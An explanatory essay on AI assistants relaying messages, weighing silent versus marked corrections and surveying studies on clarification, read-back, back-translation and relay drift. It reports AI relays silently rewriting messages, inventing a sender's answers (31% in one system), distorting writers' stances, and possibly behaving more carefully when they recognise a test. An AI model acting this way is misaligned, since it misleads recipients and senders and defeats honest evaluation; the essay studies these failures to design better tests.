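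*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is closer to a relay's task, because models had to infer something about a writer from the writing. In five of six frontier models, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when the answer was wrong. A developer could instead compare a relay's readings with what senders later confirmed, but that would take many messages. A hundred would not reliably distinguish a relay that is right 98.5% of the time, which would make one or two mistakes, from one that is right 97% of the time, which would make about three.

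The rule also adds up everyone's losses, regardless of who bears them. If the manager meant Friday and the assistant tells Priya Thursday, the manager gets the report a day early and Priya loses an evening. An assistant that counted only the manager's losses would treat this error as harmless. It would silently send the earlier date every time, even at a confidence of 0.5, because asking would count as a loss of 6 for the manager.

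Counting Priya's evening fixes that example, but the option with the best total can still be unfair to one person. A landlord who never chose the tenant's assistant shouldn't bear a large risk to spare the tenant a small question. Under a fairer version of the rule, we would consider the burden on each person separately and reject any option that saves the user a little trouble by exposing someone else to a serious error they are unlikely to notice.

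Sometimes the relay can't ask. The conference interpreter Roderick Jones would then have it admit that something is missing, but the calculation here supports relying more on the relay's own reading. Suppose the manager is on a long flight, so Priya can't get an answer either, and an error or mismatch that she notices now counts as a loss of 40 instead of 5. At 0.82, the expected loss is 40 for passing on the original words, about 17 for silent substitution and about 10 for marked substitution. Passing on the original words was reasonable earlier mainly because Priya could ring the manager. Now that she can't, she needs the assistant's best guess as well as the words.

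### When models ask

The rule is of little use to an assistant that doesn't notice its doubts or doesn't act on them. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a thousand questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified the majority of the ambiguous ones, but they also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions, they nearly always did, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

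Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less often, although the passages didn't help them recognise ambiguity. An assistant with a long history of the manager's emails may also ask less, assuming it knows the answer because it has plenty of background.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer jobs. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave the models a tool for asking a simulated colleague questions. The table shows how often each model solved a database task in at least one of three attempts, and what share of the gaps it asked about.

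| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. These drops overstate how badly the models would do at relaying messages, because missing one gap was enough to fail a task and most messages contain at most one or two doubtful points. In the last column, which is a better guide, even the best model asked about fewer than two-thirds of the gaps. Some models confidently relied on a wrong assumption and never detected a gap. Others detected a problem but carried on, or asked questions too broad to get a useful answer.

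Whether an assistant asks also depends on the software around the model. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in four *harnesses*, the programs that manage a model's tools and context. The choice of harness mattered more than the choice of model. On incomplete tasks, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three.

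Huang and colleagues also found that agents rarely ask when a restriction is unclear. When the instructions left out a restriction, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but complied with the restrictions in only 4.7% of runs. Agents couldn't have known the missing restriction without asking, so the test's design partly explains the low compliance. The result still matters for an assistant relaying a message, because it shows that agents can finish a task even when a restriction is missing. An assistant can also send "Thursday the 11th" without getting stuck, so it can't rely on getting stuck to alert it to a problem.

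Even agents that ask may do so too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran 100 office-task sessions with each of three models. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, the first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude.

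In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at fixed points instead of waiting for agents to ask. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the missing goal 10% of the way through had a success rate of 0.78, almost as high as with full instructions. At 70% of the way through, the information no longer helped. Agents that were 90% of the way through when they learned which data to use did worse than agents that never found out, with success rates of 0.25 and 0.33 respectively. A relay should ask before sending the message, because once Priya has arranged her week around a date, a correction causes her more trouble than the question would have caused the manager.

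An agent can also state its assumption and carry on, which is close to marking a substitution. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave three research agents research questions with details removed. When all the main details were missing, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases, depending on the question set. It stated an assumption in 8% to 33%. In the remaining cases, nothing in its response indicated that details were missing.

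Stating an assumption didn't make the answers better. For three of the four kinds of omission, agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than agents that noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, which would make those cases harder from the start. The result doesn't count against marking a message, since a mark helps by letting the recipient object, which nobody in this experiment could do. But it does mean that disclosing a guess shouldn't make an assistant more confident in it.

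Telling a model to ask more often isn't enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models either ask about every query or ask vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. They propose training that rewards asking at the right time and, separately, asking something useful. Training can work quite well. An agent trained with another method, described in *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in about 84% of cases.

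Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows signs of this judgement in real use too. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), though Anthropic adds that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Complexity is also a poor signal of when a relay should ask, because a request as simple as "Tell Priya I need the report by Thursday the 11th" can still need clarification.

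### Predicting what the recipient will understand

The rule needs an estimate of what the recipient will make of the original words, which for Priya was a guess. If the recipient is a language model, the relay can measure it. Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, published a method in September for estimating the chance of a misreading before sending the message:

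risk = P(task recovered ≠ task intended | message, intended task, context, recipient)

The method has a preparation stage and a sending stage.

1. Researchers give the same message to several models and have each choose what it asks for. The options are the intended task, a similar but different one, and "none of these". They repeat this six times with new wording and a new order.
2. In separate runs, the models carry out the task, so that the researchers can distinguish a misreading from a lack of ability.
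3. A predictor learns from the results to estimate the risk for a given message and recipient.
4. At the time of sending, the system may not know which model will receive the message. It estimates this from the recipient's earlier answers.
5. It generates four rewrites aimed at the features of the message most likely to cause a misreading, discards any that change the task, and sends whichever version has the lowest predicted risk, including the original if that is best.

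Yang and colleagues tested five openly available models on 6,629 factual questions. Qwen3.6 misread 1.7% of them and Nemotron-3 Nano misread 10.7%. Much of that gap came from Nemotron's tendency to pick the last option on the list, but the models' rates still differed almost fourfold after the researchers allowed for this. About a third of the misreadings led to an answer that passed the check, so looking only at results would have missed them.

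This procedure cut misreadings by 44%, from 4.16% to 2.31%. The gain came from aiming the rewrites at the risky features, since aimed rewrites did just as well when the system skipped the final choice among them. Nearly all of the rewrites kept the question and added a line saying what kind of answer it wanted, such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer." This line helped every model, so knowing which one would receive the message made almost no difference.

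The system can also send the recipient a test question to find out which model it is, if the answer is likely to improve the choice of message enough to justify asking. In a further experiment, it sent a question in 18% of cases and lowered misreadings from 3.84% to 3.79%. Perfect knowledge of the recipient would have lowered them only to 3.77%, because the best message was usually the same whichever model received it.

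The method takes the intended task as given, so the assistant still has to estimate what the manager meant. An assistant that wrongly decided the manager meant Friday could use the method to make sure another model understood "Friday." The method has also been tested only on models, with short factual questions, so the results may not apply to a person like Priya. But its most successful repair kept the original words and added to them, which suggests that a relay can often make a message clearer without replacing anything.

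### The rule applied to slips, gaps, hints and tone

The rule works best for correcting slips, because the sender would take the words back and there is usually a fact to get right. If the manager types "reprot", the assistant is almost certain of the intended word and little depends on it, so it can correct the spelling silently. The assistant's confidence about the date is 0.82 and a meeting depends on the date, so it should mark the change or ask.

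When the speaker has left out a detail, passing on the original words is often the best option because the recipient can fill the gap. Suppose Priya reads "the report" and has a 95% chance of knowing which one is meant, a 4% chance of asking and a 1% chance of unknowingly sending the wrong one. If asking counts as a loss of 5 and sending the wrong report as a loss of 100, passing on the words has an expected loss of 0.04 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.2. Silently changing them to "the quarterly sales report" has a lower expected loss only if the assistant is more than about 98.7% sure. If the message is for a contractor who started yesterday, passing on the original words is much riskier, and the assistant has more reason to ask which report the manager means.

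An assistant that spells out a hint can go wrong in two ways. It can misread the hint, or it can read it correctly and say something the sender wanted to leave unsaid. Take the tenant who remarks to her landlord that the flat is getting cold. The assistant may be 95% sure that she wants the heating repaired but, if she does, only 70% sure that she would be happy for it to ask. If an unwelcome request costs her 30, a marked request costs

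1 + 0.05 × 24 + 0.95 × 0.30 × 30 = 10.75

Asking her first carries a penalty of 6. Marking does little to reduce the larger risk here, because the landlord will still have seen the request, even with her original words beside it. If the assistant can't reach her, it should usually relay her remark in her own words. If a tenant hinted at a serious danger, such as a gas leak, the assistant would be justified in saying more.

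A change of tone is hard to catch because the facts stay the same. Priya has no reason to question a polite message, and the manager may never learn that the assistant softened a sharp one. Telling Priya about the change defeats its purpose, since "your manager put this more bluntly" reveals what the assistant was trying to hide. The remaining options are to keep the tone or ask the manager, who may be glad of the chance to reconsider.

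### Whether deniability and authorship have a price

The figure of 30 for an unwelcome request is the most open to objection. The tenant chose to hint, and a critic could say that the choice was hers to make, even if it left her worse off. An assistant that weighs her deniability against the trouble of asking has already assumed that it may give her deniability away if asking is enough trouble. It also decides how much her deniability is worth, using the same guesses about her that are in doubt.

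The rule also doesn't account for authorship. If the assistant were certain to be right, the rule would assign no harm to silent substitution, but the sender would still be committed to words she never chose or saw. Someone who finds out that an assistant has been rewriting their messages may object even if every change was accurate.

One reply is that people do trade these things for convenience. Managers let secretaries sign letters for them, and plenty of users would let an assistant fix their wording without checking the changes. The assistant also has to decide what to send whether or not anyone puts a number on deniability. A rough figure at least makes the assumptions visible, so the tenant could object that 30 is far too low.

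That reply works for senders who have agreed to the trade, as a manager does by telling a secretary to handle the letters. The tenant hasn't agreed to it. It is better to let the sender's permission determine which options are available, and to use the arithmetic only to choose among them. Without permission, an assistant shouldn't spell out an ordinary hint or change the tone, however small the expected harm. The objection applies much less to slips and most gaps, because a manager who says "Thursday the 11th" by mistake hasn't chosen those words over others.

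## Marking changes and testing whether a relay is faithful

An assistant that has decided to mark a change still has to work out how. For the manager's deadline, it could write to Priya:

> Your manager needs the report by "Thursday the 11th". The 11th is a Friday, so they probably meant Thursday the 10th. I haven't checked this with them.

This gives Priya the manager's words, the assistant's guess and the reason for it. Without the last sentence, she might assume that the manager had approved the correction. She can ring the manager, or finish by the 10th to be safe.

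### Four ways to make a change visible

The note to Priya has the original words attached and is worded to show doubt. An assistant can also read the message back to the sender before delivering it. If the message is being translated, the assistant can show the sender a back-translation, which is the translated message put back into the sender's language.

| Method | Who can catch the error | What it can miss | What it costs |
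|---|---|---|---|
| Attaching the original | The recipient | A misreading that the recipient shares, or anything in a language they can't read | A longer message, which exposes whatever the relay smoothed over |
| Wording such as "she may have meant" | The recipient | Errors the relay is sure about | The recipient has to decide or ask, and a hint comes into the open |
| Read-back | The sender | A slip that the sender makes again | The sender's time, and a delay |
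| Back-translation | The sender | Errors that disappear on the way back | The sender's time, and false alarms about good translations |

A hedge should make clear who is unsure. "The report may be due on Thursday the 10th" makes the manager sound undecided, while "they probably meant Thursday the 10th" shows that the assistant is guessing. A hedge is also much less useful without the original message. If Priya reads only "your manager probably wants it by the 10th", she knows the date is uncertain but doesn't have the manager's words to help her work out a better one.

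An assistant hedges only when it notices a doubt, so hedging doesn't flag the errors it makes confidently. Attaching the original gives the reader a chance to catch those too, which is a reason to attach it to every substitution that matters, even when the assistant feels sure. The original doesn't guarantee understanding, though. The Italians in Ren and colleagues' experiment had an accurate translation and still misread what the Spanish speakers meant most of the time.

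### Read-back

Hospitals and air traffic controllers routinely use read-back, in which the recipient repeats the message to the sender. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) tested it at three health care organisations. Laboratory staff who phoned with critical results asked the recipient to repeat them. This exposed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%). The error rate was highest in calls to physicians, with 6 errors in 95 calls.

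Asking for the repetition and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call. The total for all 822 calls was just under three hours, or about six minutes for each error corrected, which is little time if the error is a wrong potassium level. Boyd, Cumin and colleagues (2014), in *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises*, found a benefit in emergencies too, although they note that healthcare teams seldom have formal communication protocols.

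For *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) listened to ten hours of radio traffic from the Kansas City air traffic control centre. Controllers gave 1,169 clearances and instructions, and pilots read back nine of them (about 0.8%) wrongly. Eight of these errors involved a radio frequency and one an altitude. The controllers corrected seven and missed two. So even trained listeners who expect a read-back sometimes miss errors in it, though nine errors are too few to say how often.

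Read-back is good at catching mishearings but much worse at catching a speaker's slips, because when a recipient accurately repeats a wrong frequency, the controller hears no mismatch to correct. Lennertz and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of incident reports from the same centre, in which controllers giving out the wrong frequency accounted for 14% of the cases where a pilot and controller lost contact.

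If an assistant asks the manager, "Shall I tell Priya 'Thursday the 11th'?", the manager may well say yes, since they believed the date was right the first time. The assistant should read back the message it plans to send and point out the change: "I'll tell Priya Thursday the 10th, because the 11th is a Friday. Is that right?" If Priya then repeats the deadline, the manager needs to see her exact words.

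Written messages need checking too. *Tool*, a page on the same technique from the US health agency AHRQ, warns that typing errors and autocorrected spellings can change what an email or text means. Autocorrect is a minor example of a relay that changes words without marking the change.

Senders can also approve a message without noticing how it differs from what they would have said. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or only a rating of how far they agreed. Writers were asked to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time, mostly lightly. They preferred it to their own paragraph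 in 63% of cases.

About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing AI was involved. On 100-point scales, they rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more politically extreme and 7.8 points more confident. They also rated them as less angry and better educated. The distortions were smaller when the model had a full paragraph to work from, but they didn't disappear. Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make their views look more extreme, but they had approved text that did.

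In a follow-up with 669 people, some had to click through a general warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They edited and accepted the AI's text at about the same rate as everyone else. A read-back that points to one changed word may work better, though Röttger and colleagues didn't test that. A single sentence about a deadline is also easier to check than a paragraph of a hundred words. Still, the sender's approval is weak evidence that a message says what the sender would have said, particularly when it comes to tone.

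### Back-translation

Senders who don't know the recipient's language can't check a translation by reading it, so many people translate it back with the same software and compare the result with what they wrote. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this check works for emergency departments.

The researchers used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real discharge instructions into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation was adequate and how much harm it could do. Then 65 physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence, first without help and then with it. For 35 of them, the help was a back-translation by Google Translate. The other 30 saw a label from a *quality estimation* program,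 which predicts how good a translation is without a correct one to compare it with.

The table shows how many physicians in each group made the right decision on some of the sentences.

| Instruction | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
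| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee." | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid certain painkillers, including aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous translations. The quality labels were sometimes badly wrong. Of nine translations that could cause moderate or worse harm, the program labelled two as consistent with the original.

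But back-translation didn't improve the physicians' decisions overall. Mehandru and colleagues combined accuracy and confidence into a score on which 100 means being right every time with full confidence, and 0 means right and wrong answers cancel out. Quality labels raised the score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation raised it from 7.9 to 8.6, which could easily be chance. Physicians who saw quality labels did better at trusting the good translations. A back-translation contains the errors of two translations, so a good Chinese sentence can come back as odd English and lead the physician to distrust it.

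The opposite problem is more serious for a relay, because an error can disappear in the reverse translation. Suppose someone writes "A bat is stuck in the window" and means the animal. Spanish uses *murciélago* for the animal and *bate* for a baseball bat. If the software chooses *bate*, the Spanish reader will picture a baseball bat. The reverse translation then turns *bate* into "bat", and the sender gets back exactly the sentence they wrote. Both sentences read naturally, so the sender has no reason to suspect an error. The Kansas trooper's request to search a car could have passed the same check, since *buscar* is often translated back as "search".

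This happens whenever the sender's language uses one word where the recipient's uses two. It can also happen when the system doing the reverse translation repairs a clumsy sentence. A language model that still has the original in its conversation is especially likely to do this, because it can use the original to correct the sentence. A back-translation is therefore more informative if it comes from a different system that hasn't seen the original. The relay can also ask about the meaning directly ("Is the bat an animal?"), which works even if the two languages don't make the same distinctions.

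A perfect back-translation can also make senders too confident. Mehandru and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Zouhar and others in which people tried to book a hotel room in a language they didn't know. Seeing back-translations made them much more confident in their messages but didn't improve the translations.

### How recipients react to disclosed rewriting

A mark can also change what the recipient thinks of the sender. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 Japanese readers to rate the supposed writers of texts such as a thank-you letter, a political speech and an encyclopaedia entry. The researchers then told the readers that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, highlighted the relevant sentences and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had actually written all of the texts, and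 only the stated percentage varied.

As the stated AI share of a text rose, readers found its author less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, and were less keen to deal with the author again. Trust, caring and likeability fell most for letters to friends and thank-you letters. One reader doubted that an apology was sincere after being told that AI accounted for just 10% of it. Readers who knew more about AI were more forgiving. Many comments described the AI's help as appropriate, and about two-thirds of these were about texts with a stated AI share below 50%.

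*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) offers a reason for the pattern. A thank-you note is normally evidence that its sender is warm, but it is weaker evidence if AI helped write it. If so, an AI label should do no damage when a message makes the sender look cold, as a boast or an accusation does. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* cites related findings that recipients see AI use as a sign of low effort, and that users of AI writing tools consider them fine for formal messages but inauthentic for personal ones.

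If this is right, how much a mark harms the speaker depends on the kind of substitution. Priya is unlikely to think worse of her manager because an assistant noticed a clash in the calendar. A note saying that the assistant had made the message friendlier would harm the manager more, because Priya could no longer infer much about the manager from the friendliness.

None of the disclosure studies tested a note that quotes the manager, so they don't settle how people would react to the note to Priya. Nakano and colleagues showed readers which sentences AI had supposedly touched, but not what the person had written before. A note that quotes the manager shows which words are the manager's, so it may harm trust less.

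Senders also have an incentive to leave the mark out. In a further experiment by Röttger and colleagues, readers who weren't told about the AI trusted AI-assisted writers more, and were more persuaded by them, when the AI had distorted the writing more. Senders can gain trust by hiding the rewriting and tend to lose some by disclosing it. Users may therefore prefer assistants that don't mark their changes, and a company that judges its assistant by user satisfaction could end up removing the marks, even though recipients bear the risk and have no say in the choice.

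### What happens to a message along a chain

Marking changes helps people catch individual errors. To find out how often a relay makes errors, a developer has to test it. The simplest test is to pass messages through it repeatedly and compare the output with the input.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, did this with translation. They used the small open models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, plus Gemma-2-9B in some experiments. A model translated an English text into another language and back, then did the same with the result, up to 100 times. The texts were 150 news articles, 150 book summaries and 150 film scripts, or 100- to 200-word extracts from such sources. The other languages were French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese and Thai.

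One article began as a report about a lorry driver who was fined after the lorry's load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten rounds of translation through Thai with Llama, it was about a bus that had been fined $50,000. After 50, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation and there had been an explosion. After 100, the compensation had gone to a small car.

Mohamed and colleagues measured the drift with five scores that compare the wording or meaning of two texts. They also used FActScore, which breaks a text into separate claims and has another model, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check each one against the original. Facts survived best through French, German and Dutch, and worst through Thai. On the news articles, facts disappeared on average roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French, for both models. Facts disappeared faster with Mistral than with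 Llama in every language.

Longer routes did more damage. When each round went through French and Thai, with Llama and Mistral taking turns at random, the factual score fell to 0.063 out of 1 after ten rounds. With Chinese and German added, it fell to 0.054. The text also drifted when models rephrased it in English without translating it, even though they were instructed to preserve the full meaning.

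A lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, and a stricter prompt both reduced the drift. With the temperature almost at zero, Llama lost a few facts in the first two rounds through French and then held steady, while at 1.0 the text kept getting worse. Llama also preserved more when the prompt included detailed instructions to keep the original meaning than when it only asked for a translation.

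These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and few messages pass through a relay a hundred times, so the first few rounds matter more for an assistant. If one agent summarises a manager's request for a second agent, which then writes to Priya's assistant, they already form a chain of three.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) includes a telephone game that isolates the effect of the instructions. The paper mainly examines whether groups of language models behave like groups of people, and its researchers suspected that the prompts had caused some published results. In one earlier study, models had passed messages along a chain quite faithfully, but their instructions told them to do so "as accurately as possible".

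The researchers repeated that study with the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They sent 20 texts down chains of 15 relays, five times each, under three sets of instructions. The first kept the request for accuracy, the second simply asked the model to relay the message, and the third told it to be as inaccurate as possible. At each step, they measured how closely the message matched the original in meaning.

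Messages drifted significantly faster without the request for accuracy. The difference between simply relaying a message and deliberately relaying it inaccurately was not statistically significant, but the p-value was 0.079, close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the result doesn't show that the two were equally bad. It does suggest that "pass this on" leaves a model a lot of freedom, and that a developer who wants a close rendering should ask for one.

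But an instruction doesn't reliably prevent every kind of distortion. When Röttger and colleagues added 113 words to the prompt telling the models to preserve the writer's stance, the writers still came across as more extreme, and the effect was not significantly smaller. They reduced it more by training a separate model to score drafts and choosing among them, but users liked the results less.

### Whether a model can answer for the sender

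Repeated translation tests whether a relay can pass on a message without changing it. Some proposed assistants have a harder task, because they interview the sender and then answer the recipient's questions on the sender's behalf. The November 2025 paper *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* reports a preliminary evaluation of one such system, LAAC ("LLM as a Communicator").

LAAC has three parts, all running on Anthropic's Claude. An interviewer asks the sender what they want to communicate. An extractor turns the interview into structured notes, which the sender can review. A third part uses the notes to answer the recipient's questions. The researchers tried it on five published computer science papers, with an expert playing the author in each interview.

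They looked at three things:

- *Capture of intent.* The notes were about 85% to 90% accurate on a paper's abstract and main contributions, but only 60% to 70% on detailed methods and statistics. An author who gave a result of 94.3% might find that the notes said only that accuracy was high.
- *Consistency.* The researchers ran the extractor ten times on one interview, at various temperatures. A limitation that the author had mentioned appeared in seven of the ten sets of notes. Lower temperatures made the notes more consistent but sometimes lost finer points.
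- *Invented content.* Across 50 questions, the system answered 82% of the directly answerable ones accurately. When the notes didn't contain the answer, it made up a plausible one 31% of the time.

Invented answers are especially dangerous in a relay. Suppose Priya asks the manager's assistant, "Does this include the October figures?", and the manager never mentioned them. If the assistant answers "Yes", it has made up the manager's answer. Asking for the manager's original words won't reveal this unless the assistant admits there are none.

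With only five papers and 50 questions, the percentages are rough, and other prompts or newer models might do much better. The researchers propose remedies similar to the marks described above. They want senders to confirm the notes before any recipient sees them, and each note to link to the sender's own statement so that the recipient can check it.

### How a similarity score can reward the wrong message

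Most scores in these tests measure how closely a message resembles a reference text. This works when the relay is supposed to change nothing, but works badly when some changes are right, as with the manager's deadline.

One of Mohamed and colleagues' measures, ROUGE-1, counts the words that two texts share. A common version of the score is

score = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the message + words in the reference)

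If a manager said "Thursday the 11th" but meant Thursday the 10th, a tester's reference could be either "Your manager needs the report by Thursday the 11th" or the same sentence with the intended date.

| Message to Priya | Score against the manager's words | Score against the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The words unchanged | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Silently changed to "Thursday the 10th" | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Silently changed to "Friday the 11th" | 0.89 | 0.78 |
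| The marked note at the start of this section | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The right correction and the wrong one get the same score when compared with the manager's words, because each changes one word in nine. The marked note scores by far the worst against either reference. It contains every word of both, but the 18 extra words that explain the doubt count against it. Training a relay to raise this score would therefore train it to leave out such explanations.

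Scores that compare meanings instead of words are less crude, but they have a similar weakness. "Friday the 11th" and "Thursday the 10th" are close in meaning by most standards, and a changed date barely affects the score of a long message. Checking claims one by one, as FActScore does, would catch the wrong date. But it would also mark down "they probably meant Thursday the 10th" as a claim that the original doesn't support, and treat a wrong deadline as no worse than a wrong greeting. Similarity doesn't measure whether Priya ends up with the right date or at least knows that it is in doubt, which is what matters to her.

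### A test set for relays

A better test checks whether the recipient understood what the sender meant. Before the relay sees a message, the sender writes down its intended meaning and which changes they would accept. The tester hides this note from the relay, just as researchers testing facilitated communication hid the residents' pictures from the helpers. After the relay delivers the message, the tester asks the recipient a practical question, such as "When will you send the report?", and compares the answer with the sender's note.

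The set should include all four kinds of substitution and, for each kind, messages that look as if they need changing but don't.

| Kind | The relay should change it, mark it or ask | The relay should leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | "Thursday the 11th", from a manager who means the 10th | "I'll pay you back on the 31st of June", as a joke that means never |
| Gap | "Send me the report", to a new contractor who has three of them | "Bring the thing we talked about", because someone else may see the message and it's their birthday present |
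| Hint | "I have to work", from someone who has asked the assistant to give Paul a plain answer | "It's getting cold in the flat", from a tenant who doesn't want to ask |
| Tone | A curt refusal, with the instruction to make it friendlier | A final warning from a manager who is usually patient |

The deliberate slips are the most important test items to get right, because without them a relay that corrects everything odd will score very well. Ideally, the same words appear as a mistake in one item and deliberately in another, with only the context changed. If the 11th isn't a Thursday, "Thursday the 11th" is a mistake when the manager is setting a deadline. But if the manager says, "Tell Priya the client's invitation says Thursday the 11th," the message is meant to point out the mismatch, and if the assistant fixes the date, Priya won't know why the manager sent it.

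The test also needs plenty of ordinary messages in which nothing is wrong, and it shouldn't look like a test. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that six leading 2026 models, when shown the instructions from published simulations, correctly identified what the experiment was about in 65% of cases. A relay that recognises a test of faithfulness may be more careful than usual, so the tester should mix the test items into a normal day's messages.

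Suppose a test has 200 messages. Of these, 40 contain mistakes the sender would want corrected, 40 contain deliberate oddities, and 120 are ordinary. The invented results below compare an eager relay, which corrects most things that look wrong, with a cautious one.

| | Eager relay | Cautious relay |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corrections | 4 of 40 (10%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Wrong changes to deliberate oddities | 20 of 40 (50%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
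| Wrong changes to ordinary messages | 4 of 120 (3.3%) | 0 of 120 (0%) |
| All wrong changes | 24 of 160 (15%) | 4 of 160 (2.5%) |
| Messages handled correctly | 172 of 200 (86%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |

A single accuracy figure makes the two relays look equally good, although one makes six times as many wrong changes and the other misses six times as many corrections. If a relay notices a real slip but corrects it to the wrong date, the tester should count that as a wrong change, because Priya would have been better off with the original words.

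The separate figures also let a developer predict errors in real use, where most messages are ordinary. Of 1,000 messages, perhaps 20 need a correction, 20 are deliberately odd and 960 are ordinary. At the rates in the table, the eager relay would miss 2 corrections and make 42 wrong changes, 32 of them to ordinary messages. The cautious relay would miss 12 corrections and make 2 wrong changes. Most of the eager relay's errors would therefore be on ordinary messages, even though it wrongly changed only 3.3% of them in the test.

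The tester should record which wrong changes the relay left unmarked, because a marked change gives the recipient a chance to object. The tester should also count needless questions and notes separately, since otherwise a relay could get a perfect score by querying every message. LAAC's notes varied from run to run, so the tester should send each message through the relay several times.

Even then, a small test can miss a relay's errors. The cautious relay changed none of the 120 ordinary messages, but a relay that wrongly changes 2.5% of such messages would still get through 120 without an error about one time in twenty. That relay would wrongly change about 24 of the 960 ordinary messages.
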